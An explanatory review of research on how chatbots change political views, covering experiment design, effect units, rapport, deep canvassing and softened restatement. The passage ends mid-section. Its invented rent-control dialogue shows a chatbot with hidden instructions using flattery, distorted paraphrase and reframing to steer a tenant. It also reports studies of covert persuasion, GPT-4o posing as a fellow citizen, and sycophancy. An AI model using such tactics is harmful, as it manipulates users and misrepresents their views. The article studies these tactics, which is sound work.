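# How chatbots persuade in political conversation: rapport, softened restatement and reframing

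## What a persuasive chatbot conversation is and how its effect is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and generate replies one small piece of text at a time. People sometimes discuss politics with them. Since about 2024, political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have run large experiments to test whether these conversations can change a person's political views, and by how much.

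*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as altering someone's "belief, position or opinion on a specific matter". Most of the experiments measure attitudes, meaning how far a person supports or opposes something. A chatbot conversation is persuasive if the chatbot's replies push the person's attitude in a particular direction.

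That direction often comes from the system prompt, a set of instructions that the chatbot's operator writes and the user normally does not see. Two people can open what looks like the same chatbot and get different treatment because one line of the system prompt differs. For the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some participants an ordinary assistant and others the same assistant with an added instruction to argue against each participant's earlier position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

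A chatbot can change people's opinions even when its instructions don't mention persuasion. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people talk aloud with the model GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They told the model to hold one of the two positions if it was tenable, but never told it to persuade. People's opinions still shifted. They shifted somewhat even when the model had no assigned position, so a model can evidently have a leaning from its training.

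### Messages and dialogues

Campaigns have traditionally relied on static messages, such as leaflets, television advertisements and emails, which the writer finishes before anyone sees them. Even a message that a language model has tailored to the reader's age and party is static, because the reader's reactions can't change what comes next.

In a dialogue, each reply depends on what the person has just written, so the persuader can find out which objection matters and respond to it. The person can also argue back, which *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) treats as the main difference between the two formats. Participants in that study debated matters of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with a partner described as either a chatbot or another person. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. People argued less and were more persuaded when they believed the partner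 was a chatbot.

The evidence is mixed on whether dialogue is the more persuasive format overall. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain from a six-turn exchange.

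### An invented dialogue on rent control

In the invented dialogue below, a tenant talks with a chatbot whose system prompt contains an instruction to lower support for rent control, a law that limits what landlords may charge. A turn is one message from the person and the chatbot's reply.

In turn 1, the tenant writes, "My rent has gone up by a third in two years. The city has to cap rents on every apartment. Nothing else will keep families here." The chatbot replies with affirmation: "That sounds exhausting, and it's clear how much you care about your neighbours. You've obviously thought hard about this."

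Turn 2 shows softened restatement. The tenant writes, "I have. Landlords charge whatever the law lets them charge, so the law has to stop them." The chatbot replies, "So you feel that some limits on rent increases might be worth considering, at least in certain cases."

In turn 3, the chatbot raises a new question. The tenant writes, "I guess so, yes." The chatbot replies, "Then maybe the real issue isn't caps at all, but why the city has so few homes. What do you think would get more of them built?"

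The first reply is validation. It praises the tenant without agreeing or disagreeing about rent, which helps build rapport, the sense of being on good terms. The second reply softens the tenant's claim by changing "has to" to "might be worth considering" and "every apartment" to "certain cases", and it drops the claim that nothing else will work. The tenant doesn't object. The third reply is a reframing, which changes the question from whether to cap rents to how to build homes, and the chatbot never gives a reason against rent control.

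This three-step sequence is a descriptive pattern with roots in canvassing, counselling and sales, not an established technique with its own literature. Deep canvassers listen at length, without judgment, before they try to persuade. Counsellors learn a move that UNC's *Motivational Interviewing Workshop* (2018) lists as "agreeing with a twist", in which they first side with what the client has said and then reframe it. Salespeople have a formula known as *Feel, felt, found*, in which they tell the buyer that they understand the feeling, mention somebody who felt the same, and then describe how that person found that things were not so bad. A sales chapter, O'Reilly's *Feel felt found*, presents the formula as a "covert language pattern" for overcoming objections. The rent-control dialogue clearly resembles these methods, but that is not evidence that the sequence works when a chatbot uses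 it.

### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on chatbot persuasion comes from one basic design, which the *Levers* experiments follow closely. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited British adults online and gave each a random political issue. Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. A computer then randomly assigned them to one of many conditions. In the main conditions, a chatbot tried to persuade them over two to ten turns, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for each person's initial ratings.

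Researchers need a control group even when they know what people thought beforehand, because people's answers drift for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. People may think about the question for longer, or answer a little carelessly the second time. The control group's answers drift in the same way, so subtracting their average change removes the drift.

The meaning of a result depends partly on what the control group does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had their control group chat with ChatGPT on a neutral topic, which cancels out any effect of simply chatting with a machine. Frantzi and colleagues asked their control group to record a short spoken statement of their views on feminism. This comparison is stricter in one respect, because both groups put their opinions into words.

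If researchers measure support only before and after the conversation, they can tell that the tenant's support fell but not at which turn. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing (2026)* describes a design in which participants also state their support after each message they receive. However, frequent questions may themselves affect the answers. Frantzi and colleagues worried about this even with two measurements, so they asked only one question about feminism and placed it among decoy questions on social media and climate change to make people less inclined to stick to their first answer.

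A common objection to this design is that participants guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. Follow-up surveys partly address this. In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted people five to ten months later and still detected a small effect of the AI conversations, which would be surprising if people had only been trying to please the researchers at the time.

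The design's other weakness is that it measures attitudes rather than actions, which is harder to fix within the design itself. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, let participants sign real petitions with their name and email address. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

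### Three units for one result

Researchers report effects in several units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another.

Suppose 1,000 city residents rate their agreement with the statement "The city should cap rents on every apartment" from 0 to 100. Two groups of 500 each start with an average of 60. The control group chats about cooking and ends at 58. The other group talks with a chatbot that argues against rent control and ends at 48. The second group's average fell 12 points, but the control group's fell 2 points without hearing the argument, so the effect is a 10-point drop.

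The second unit is the standard deviation, a common measure of how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 10-point shift is an effect of 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations. This unit lets researchers compare studies that use different scales.

For the third, researchers recode every answer as support or no support, here counting anything above 50 as support, and compare the share of supporters in each group. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 63 percent of the control group and 47 percent of the persuaded group support the cap, a gap of 16 percentage points.

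Now run the same invented experiment among committed supporters of rent control, whose answers cluster tightly near the top of the scale.

| | City residents | Committed supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average after the control chat | 58 | 85 |
| Average after the persuasive chat | 48 | 75 |
| Standard deviation of answers | 25 | 10 |
| Shift along the scale | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
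| Standard deviation effect | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Shift in the share in support | 16 percentage points | under 1 percentage point |

The chatbot moved both groups by 10 points. Among the committed supporters, this is a very large effect in standard deviations, but it would change almost no votes because hardly anyone crossed the midpoint. When ratings are recoded as votes, the measured effect depends on how many people start near the midpoint. An average also doesn't show how the movement is distributed. A shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

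"Percentage points" is ambiguous because it can refer to distance along a scale or to a share of people. Velez and colleagues report the effect of one openly persuasive conversation in three ways. It moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. It also moved hypothetical votes on a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, with neutral answers counted as votes against. A five-point scale is four points long, so 0.49 points is about 12 percent of its length. That 12 percent is the fairer figure to compare with the shift of roughly 10 points in the *Levers* experiments. Using the 21-point figure would suggest that the chatbot was twice as persuasive as those in *Levers*.

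Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a 10-point shift to someone walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

### Causes and associations

Random assignment lets researchers conclude that the chatbot caused the shift. A coin toss assigns people to groups regardless of how stubborn, well informed or tired they are, so in large groups these traits balance out. The only systematic difference between the groups is then the conversation they had. This holds only if researchers compare the groups as they were assigned. The balance is lost if many people quit one group halfway through, or if the analyst picks out those who chatted longest.

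Much of what is known about the three moves comes from a different method, in which researchers collect transcripts and then mark which techniques appear in each. Frantzi and colleagues used a second language model to label 452 conversations this way. The model's labels agreed with their own about 92 percent of the time on a test set, so the labels look dependable, but it is harder to know what can be inferred from them.

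If tenants who heard their view restated in softer terms changed their minds less than other tenants did, softening might be a poor tactic. It is just as possible that the chatbot softened more often with people who had stated their view forcefully, and that forceful people are harder to move. The person's behaviour affects the chatbot's, and both are connected to the outcome. This concern applies to the feminism conversations, where the model treated users differently depending on their views. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the stated reasons of 92 percent of the users who already agreed and only 25 percent of those who did not. Frantzi and colleagues therefore describe their results on flattery and opinion change as "descriptive associations rather than causal estimates". Validation and reframing also each appeared in more than nine conversations out of ten,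 which leaves very few conversations without them for comparison.

The remedy is to assign the technique itself at random. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in the *Levers* experiments through the system prompt, using separate instructions for deep canvassing, moral reframing (an appeal to values the listener already holds) and several other strategies. The deep canvassing and moral reframing instructions were both less persuasive than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. However, an instruction changes many things about a conversation at once, so the experiment measures the instruction's effect but does not fully show which of those changes caused it.

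No published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence from the rent-control dialogue, but some have tested parts of it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the first two moves. They paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and, in some pairs, gave one person an AI assistant that suggested ways to validate the partner's view, restate it or phrase a message more politely. Policy positions did not change, but the assistant was meant to improve the conversation and never tried to reframe the issue, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots that are meant to persuade. The later experiment on theories of persuasion, by Argyle and colleagues, included a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. It was often the least persuasive version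 they tested.

There is even less evidence on the order of the moves, and it points to a different order. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion (2026)*, a small model trained to persuade opened about 80 percent of the time with questions about the other party's concerns, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for commitment. A proper test of the sequence would compare a group whose chatbot makes all three moves in order with separate groups whose chatbot leaves one out, changes the order, or simply argues its case.

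## Establishing rapport

Experiments with human canvassers give less support than one might expect to campaigners' and salespeople's long-held assumption that people are easier to persuade once they feel liked and understood. The evidence from chatbots is more limited but suggests something similar.

### How a conversation builds rapport

The most obvious way to build rapport is validation, as in the chatbot's praise for the tenant. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o talked with Americans about transgender rights. One participant wrote that they did not recognise people who see themselves as trans, but could live with them. GPT-4o replied that it was "good to hear that you're open to living alongside transgender people" and did not address the first part of the remark.

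A speaker can also build rapport by matching the other person's vocabulary, tone or mood. According to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), people enjoy talking to an AI system more when it mimics their emotions and behaviour, which makes trust and rapport easier to establish. However, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites work by Ruijten in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of the system but did not make it more persuasive. People liked a dominant style less, but it persuaded them more.

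Listening without judgment means asking for someone's view, showing interest in the answer and not criticizing it. A canvasser can do much of this by nodding, but a text chatbot has to do it in writing, by asking follow-up questions and referring to what the person has said.

Self-disclosure, or telling someone about oneself, often encourages them to do the same. This is awkward for a chatbot, which has no childhood, neighbours or landlord to talk about. Crabtree and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o allowed simulated personal stories, and in one conversation the model wrote "for those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", as if it were a fellow citizen. A chatbot can avoid this pretence by telling true stories about other people.

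### Rapport and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users, agree with them or avoid challenging them. It can look like rapport-building, because both often involve praise, but a model can be sycophantic without trying to persuade anyone. For example, a model that flatters someone who wants advice about a friend usually isn't promoting a position. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Cheng and colleagues in which several models gave more sycophantic advice than people did.

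Rapport and sycophancy also differ in whose position changes. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the tenant that the city should cap every rent, and the tenant would have left with the same opinion, perhaps more firmly held. The chatbot in the dialogue praises the tenant, then steers them away from that opinion. Rapport doesn't require flattery, since a good canvasser can listen patiently to a view without praising it and then disagree with it. In the feminism conversations that Frantzi and colleagues studied, sycophancy was not associated with opinion change.

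### Why rapport might help

*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to expect good listening to make a persuader more effective. It may make people less defensive, lead them to think more carefully about the subject, and improve their opinion of the persuader.

The theory behind deep canvassing focuses most on defensiveness. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, argue that people often resist persuasion to protect their self-image. Changing their minds means admitting they were wrong, and it can make them feel easily manipulated. This is harder when the persuader condemns their view and easier when the persuader listens respectfully.

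People who explain their view to an attentive listener may think about it more carefully and notice gaps in it. They may also say something in favour of the other side, and find it more convincing because they said it themselves. However, careful thinking can also work against the persuader. It makes people more likely to notice when the persuader's argument is weak, and explaining their own view at length lets them rehearse the reasons for it.

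People may give more weight to a claim when they like and trust whoever makes it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* points out that this works equally well for sound arguments and for manipulation. It also identifies a particular risk with AI, because a system can seem to have formed a bond with the user when it has no emotions or bonds.

### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassers exchange personal stories with voters as well as listening to them. They work mainly on doorsteps, where a long conversation lasts about ten minutes. In the version that Kalla and Broockman tested on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants, the conversation went like this:

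1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks the voter's view on an immigration policy, and asks what considerations the voter sees on each side.
2. The canvasser asks about the voter's own experience with immigrants, and then for a story about a time when someone showed the voter compassion when they really needed it. If the voter says something hostile, the canvasser stays curious and does not criticise it.
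3. The canvasser tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about themselves if they are one.
4. The canvasser asks questions that encourage the voter to work out what the stories imply, ideally aloud.
5. Towards the end, the canvasser corrects common misconceptions, explains why they support more welcoming policies, and asks whether the conversation has changed the voter's mind.

The method became well known through a field experiment in Miami, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016). In it, 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters, some about transgender people and the others, as a control group, about recycling. The canvassers asked voters in the first group to recall a time when other people had judged them for being different, and to relate it to what transgender people experience. Afterwards, these voters rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly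 than the control group did on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that runs from cold to warm, and the difference was still there three months later. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

The researchers presented their surveys as general opinion research unrelated to the canvassing, so voters had little reason to give answers that would please the canvassers. But the researchers compared the whole conversation with a chat about recycling, so we can't tell which part of the conversation changed people's minds.

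In 2018, Kalla and Broockman tested whether exchanging stories helps canvassers persuade voters in Tennessee and California. They randomly assigned voters to a full conversation about immigration that included an exchange of stories, a shortened one with the same arguments and corrections but no stories, or a brief chat on an unrelated topic as a control. The full conversation raised support for inclusive policies by 0.11 standard deviations after about a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. Voters assigned to it strongly supported 33 percent of the inclusive policies in the survey, compared with 29 percent in the control group. These averages include people who opened the door and then declined to talk, so the effect on those who had the conversation was larger. The shortened conversation had no detectable effect.

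These shifts were small, but they persisted through an election campaign in which immigration was a major topic. Two further experiments on attitudes towards transgender people found average effects of 0.08 standard deviations on the doorstep and 0.04 by phone. In one version of the doorstep experiment, canvassers also reduced prejudice by showing voters a video of a transgender woman describing what happened when a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilets. These canvassers told no stories of their own and didn't ask voters for any.

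The comparison between the full and shortened conversations doesn't isolate the effect of listening, though it is often taken as evidence for it. The full conversation contained more listening, but it also contained more stories and lasted 11 minutes on average, against 5 for the shortened one. Any of these differences could explain why it worked better.

### Separating the listening from the story

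Santoro and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the effects of listening and storytelling separately. Professional canvassers discussed unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people in the United States in video conversations of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser would practise high-quality, non-judgmental listening. Participants therefore got both the story and the listening, only the story, only the listening, or neither.

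With four such groups, researchers can measure the story's effect both among people whose canvasser listened well and among people whose canvasser did not. If rapport makes people more receptive, the story should have a larger effect when the canvasser listened well.

The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, both immediately and five weeks later, but adding high-quality listening did not make it more effective. Listening did lead people to think better of the canvassers and to think more about the subject, which are two of the ways it was supposed to increase persuasion.

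One possible explanation is that people absorbed in a story respond to it whether or not they feel heard, as The Varsity's research summary *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025) reports. Another is that people know that liking someone is a poor reason to change their minds about immigration policy.

*Harmony in Political Discourse?* (Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, 2025) reports several studies of political conversation in which people became more open towards political opponents when somebody listened to them well, but did not change their political attitudes. This openness is useful to anyone who wants less hostile politics, though it isn't persuasion.

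### Is ten minutes with a stranger a fair test?

In deep canvassing, about ten minutes is clearly enough to establish rapport, even though canvassers are strangers too. The conversations were also long enough for people to notice the listening, which doesn't always happen in this kind of research. In *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, for example, training people to listen made only a small difference, partly because they were discussing their strengths of character and listened well even without training. Santoro and colleagues chose a subject on which people disagree, and their participants thought better of the canvassers who listened.

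The experiment is a weaker test of rapport in general, because all the persuasion in it came from a story, and stories already provoke less counter-argument than direct claims do. There may have been little defensiveness left for the listening to reduce. Goodwill might help more when a chatbot lists reasons against rent control.

Rapport may also help by keeping people in the conversation. Participants in the experiment had agreed to a video call, which is harder to leave than a chat window or a canvasser on the doorstep. In the 2018 canvass, about 30 percent of the voters whom canvassers reached for the full conversation did not finish it. If a warm opening persuades more people to stay, more people will hear the argument, even if the opening doesn't make it more persuasive to those who would have stayed anyway.

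Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, offer some evidence that friendly small talk can matter. They recruited 480 people in Japan for text chats about healthy eating. Some participants first had five turns of casual conversation with a chatbot called Yuu, which was instructed to be empathetic and talk about itself. A second chatbot then urged both the participant and Yuu to eat better. Participants' attitudes changed most when they had chatted with Yuu beforehand and Yuu then accepted the advice. They changed less when Yuu remained unconvinced, even after the same chat. This is limited evidence about political conversation, because participants built rapport with a fellow listener rather than the persuader, and few people have strong political feelings about healthy eating.

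### Deep canvassing by chatbot

Deep canvassing is expensive because it requires trained people to knock on a great many doors. Several teams have therefore tried to automate it.

Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, built a social media chatbot to reduce prejudice against transgender people, using scripts based on those from the original canvassing study. The chatbot detected which topic a person had raised and sent a relevant message the researchers had written in advance. Some messages gave information and others described another person's experiences. The chatbot could not compose a new reply to what someone had just told it, which limits how much people could feel heard.

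The estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. However, the groups lost participants at different rates. If the people who quit the chatbot conversation were mostly those it annoyed, the results from those who stayed would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it was. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore also calculated the range of effects possible under different assumptions about the missing participants. That range includes zero, so the results are encouraging at best.

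Crabtree and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to connect with participants, draw out and validate their values, find common ground and only then argue for transgender rights in terms of those values. They randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to either about six exchanges with the model or no conversation. Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to the model rated transgender people 4 to 5 points more warmly out of 100 than those who had not. They also agreed more with statements supporting transgender rights, by roughly 0.1 standard deviations.

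A week later, most of the effects were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the most thoroughly adjusted analysis, the gain in warmth had fallen from 3.9 points to 1.7. The gain in agreement had barely changed, at about 0.09 standard deviations, but fewer than half of the participants had returned and the estimate was much less certain. It is therefore unclear whether any of the effects lasted.

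This experiment can't show what the validation contributed, because every participant in the chatbot group received it along with the rest of the treatment, and the control group had nothing to read or discuss. Participants were also much more likely to drop out of the chatbot group, at 12 percent against 1.5 percent. In the transcripts, people warmed more when the model's moral appeals fitted their own values, which hints that the argument itself mattered. But the researchers did not randomize how well the appeals fitted, and the model appealed mainly to fairness in about nine conversations out of ten, whatever the participant cared about most.

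In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 Americans talk to a language model either about undocumented immigrants, in the manner of a deep canvasser, or, as a control, about their smartphone preferences. The conversations about immigrants reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election season, prejudice was still about 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale.

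The researchers then searched the transcripts for predictors of attitude change. The strongest was a sequence in which the model asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the model told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information did not predict change. This is an association, but it agrees with Santoro and colleagues' experimental finding that the story mattered. The model's question may have helped mainly by leading into the story.

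So a chatbot can deliver something like a deep canvass and shift attitudes about as much as a human canvasser does, although people who enrol in an online study are easier to reach than people canvassed at home. None of these experiments shows that the method persuades better than plain argument, and the weak results of the deep-canvassing instruction in the *Levers* experiments suggest that it may not.

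### Trust that builds over days

People often return to the same chatbot for months, and the results from ten-minute conversations may not apply to such long use. In a somewhat longer study by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people talked with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row, about their relationships with other people. For one group, the model retained nothing between sessions. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for the third, it had a profile based on a long survey that the participant had filled in.

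People in all three groups reported feeling closer to the model over time, by about 0.15 points per session. They also disclosed more about themselves and became more willing to take the model's advice. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close they felt, which suggests that people can warm to a chatbot that remembers nothing about them if they keep talking to it.

Personalisation even seemed to backfire at first. After the first session, people who used either personalised model were less inclined to take its advice than people who used the plain one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model may seem intrusive if it appears to know someone before building rapport. That can't fully explain the result, because the model with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions to personalise replies may also have made its advice less appealing.

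Closeness and willingness to take advice rose together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. No group answered the daily questions without talking to a model, so some of the rise could reflect growing familiarity with the study. Accepting personal advice, such as how to reconcile with a sister, is also very different from changing one's mind about a political issue like rent control.

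In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 people who talked with one of four leading models about subjects such as climate change. They concluded that the models persuaded only psychologically susceptible people, partly through those people's trust in AI. But people can trust AI in general before their first conversation with a chatbot, so this trust is not the same as rapport with a particular chatbot.

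In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant's hidden arguments about basic income had little effect. This result doesn't show how people would respond if a chatbot they had come to like argued with them openly.

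## Restating a person's view in softer terms

The chatbot's second move in the rent-control dialogue is softened restatement, in which it restates the tenant's view in weaker words. If the tenant doesn't object, the conversation continues as though they held the milder view. It is less certain whether they come to hold it, and the evidence is mostly indirect.

### What a paraphrase can change

A paraphrase is unfaithful when it changes something the speaker would care about, such as how strong a demand is, how many cases a claim covers, what the claim is about, how certain the speaker is, or what reasons they gave. Leaving something out is not a fault in itself, since every paraphrase does.

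The chatbot restated the tenant's view as, "So you feel that some limits on rent increases might be worth considering, at least in certain cases." A faithful paraphrase of the tenant's first two messages would have been, "You're sure the city must cap rents on every apartment, because landlords charge as much as the law allows and nothing else will keep families here."

| | Tenant | Faithful paraphrase | Softened restatement |
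|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | "has to" | "must" | "might be worth considering" |
| Scope | "every apartment" | "every apartment" | "certain cases" |
| Certainty | "nothing else will" | "you're sure" | "you feel" |
| Reasons | landlords charge what the law allows | the same reason | none |
| Target | rents | rents | rent increases |

The chatbot's sentence makes all five changes. The change of target is the easiest to miss. A cap on rents could bring the tenant's rent down, but a limit on future increases would leave it a third higher than it was two years ago. Leaving out the tenant's reason also matters, because the chatbot then doesn't have to answer it.

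### Softening the chatbot's own disagreement

A chatbot can hedge its own claims, for example by telling a tenant who supports rent caps, "I may be wrong, but caps might lead some owners to stop letting." People easily confuse hedging with softened restatement because both use words like "might" and "some". But softened restatement weakens the tenant's claim, while hedging weakens only the chatbot's and gives the tenant more room to disagree.

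Minson (2026), who studies disagreement, recommends hedging to show that one recognises exceptions to nearly every rule. Hedging is the first step in a four-part recipe called H.E.A.R. In the version in the Shorenstein Center's *To have better disagreements, change your words*, restating the other person's position is a separate step, and the speaker isn't told to make that position milder. Counting how often chatbots hedge therefore doesn't show how often they soften what users say.

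### Reflections in counselling

The professional technique closest to softened restatement is reflection, the paraphrasing that counsellors use in motivational interviewing, a method William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed. A simple reflection restates what the client said, and a complex one adds a guess about what the client means or feels. The article *Motivational Interviewing* describes reflection as a form of hypothesis testing. A wrong guess can still be useful, because clients may clarify their thoughts by correcting it.

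Counsellors sometimes deliberately make a reflection weaker or stronger than the client's words. UNC School of Medicine (2025) reproduces an example from Miller and Rollnick in which a client dislikes her mother's comments about her parenting. If the counsellor calls her "a bit annoyed", she answers "I'll say!" and complains further. If the counsellor calls her "really furious", she says she isn't that angry. The Center for Care Innovations' *Glossary of MI Terms* calls the stronger version an amplified reflection.

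If the counsellors' rule of thumb applied to political conversations, softened restatement would backfire. The tenant would answer, "No, every apartment," and perhaps feel more strongly about it than before. A chatbot that wanted to lower support for caps would do better to exaggerate the tenant's view and let them retreat from it. But the rule is about feelings, is illustrated only with a short exchange, and may not apply to opinions about housing policy. It also depends on the counsellor waiting for a reply after the paraphrase. A chatbot can add a new question in the same message, which is easier to respond to than the paraphrase.

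Some evidence suggests that people follow the side a counsellor reflects. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with patients with schizophrenia. Patients usually spoke in favour of taking their medication after the therapist reflected a statement in favour of it, and against it after the therapist reflected a statement against it. This is probably partly because a patient who has just complained about a drug is likely to go on complaining whatever the therapist does. Still, practitioners do use reflections to steer clients. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, an article on motivational interviewing for vets, describes reflective listening as a way to selectively reinforce what clients say in favour of change.

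In a double-sided reflection, the counsellor states both halves of a mixed feeling. *Interpersonal style should be included in taxonomies of behavior change techniques* gives the pattern: on the one hand you would like to change, but on the other hand changing would mean giving something up. The method is meant for people with such mixed feelings. Miller and Rollnick's definition, quoted in SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), describes a style for addressing "the common problem of ambivalence about change". The tenant, however, has expressed no ambivalence, so if the chatbot said, "You want caps, but you also worry about supply," it would be attributing a new doubt to them.

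Developers have already built chatbots that reflect a person's statements back to them. *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* used GPT-4 to write reflections that link a smoker's latest remark to earlier ones, and *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* also concerns smokers. Work on smoking can't show how faithfully a model paraphrases someone's political opinion.

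### Summaries that invite agreement

Sociologists who study conversation call a summary of what someone has just said a formulation. The classic analysis is *Formulations as conversational objects* (Heritage and Watson, 1979). *Formulations in first encounters* (Hak and de Boer, 1996) describes a formulation as preserving part of what the speaker said, deleting part and transforming the rest. The speaker is then expected to confirm or reject it. Confirming is easier, because rejecting it implies that the other person hasn't followed and casts doubt on what the two of them have established so far.

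One of Heritage and Watson's examples comes from a radio interview with a woman who had won a slimming award. She said she had once been so unhappy that she almost jumped in the river. The interviewer replied, "You really were prepared to commit suicide because you were a big fatty." This was cruder than her account and gave a simpler cause, yet she answered "Yes" and carried on. People do sometimes reject a restatement. In another interview, the interviewer concluded that the respondent might use the law against unions again. The respondent, who evidently had a public position to protect, answered, "Not necessarily against unions".

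*Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) gives an example closer to the tenant's. A client said he wanted more freedom to go sailing, go walking and meet people. The therapist summarised this as wanting to fill his days with things he loved once he had got his life sorted out. The therapist had added the condition about sorting out his life, but after half a second the client quietly said yes. The paper also cites Drew's work on industrial disputes, where a negotiator may describe the other side's proposals in a way that helps his or her own. A chatbot instructed to persuade is in much the same position as that negotiator.

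In Tomaino's experiment, people argued less when they believed their partner was a chatbot. This gives some reason to doubt that people correct a machine more readily than a person, even though a machine has no feelings to hurt.

### Why agreeing to a milder version might change a view

The tenant's "I guess so, yes" could affect their attitude because people partly work out what they think from what they have said and done. After agreeing to "some limits", the tenant may conclude that this is roughly their view. They may also begin to defend it and so persuade themselves.

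The closest evidence comes from research on choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly alter a person's answers and see whether the person notices. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran two such experiments in Sweden, with 140 and 232 participants. The procedure was the same in both:

1. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 policy statements on a scale from 0 to 100.
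2. The experimenter went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these to the other side of the midpoint, so that agreement became disagreement or the reverse.
3. Half the participants only read out their apparent position. The other half also explained why they held it. Anyone could press a button to change an answer.
4. Participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

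Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. Although the experimenters offered no arguments, attitudes moved 12 to 13 points towards the false answer within minutes, compared with attitudes on the unaltered statements. These figures include the altered answers that participants corrected. A week later the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

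The shifts were larger for the answers that participants accepted. Across the two experiments combined, attitudes moved about 20 points when participants had only read out the false answer and about 30 when they had also given reasons for it. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points.

These larger figures need some care because they cover only the altered answers that participants failed to correct. Participants were less sure of those answers, so their opinions were easier to change. The group that gave reasons also corrected slightly more answers, so the ones it accepted may have involved the most pliable opinions. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, they could not detect a difference between the two groups. The experiments are fairly convincing evidence that a false record of one's own view can change that view for at least a week, but weaker evidence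 that giving reasons deepens the change.

### Moving answers towards the middle

The Swedish experiments reversed people's opinions, whereas softened restatement only weakens them. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) came closer to softened restatement in *Depolarizing American voters*, where they moved people's answers towards the middle. They asked people in New York, during the week of the first presidential debate of 2016, to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courage and experience, by marking a point on a line between the two candidates. While each person filled in the form, an experimenter filled in a copy with more moderate marks, then secretly pasted it over the original.

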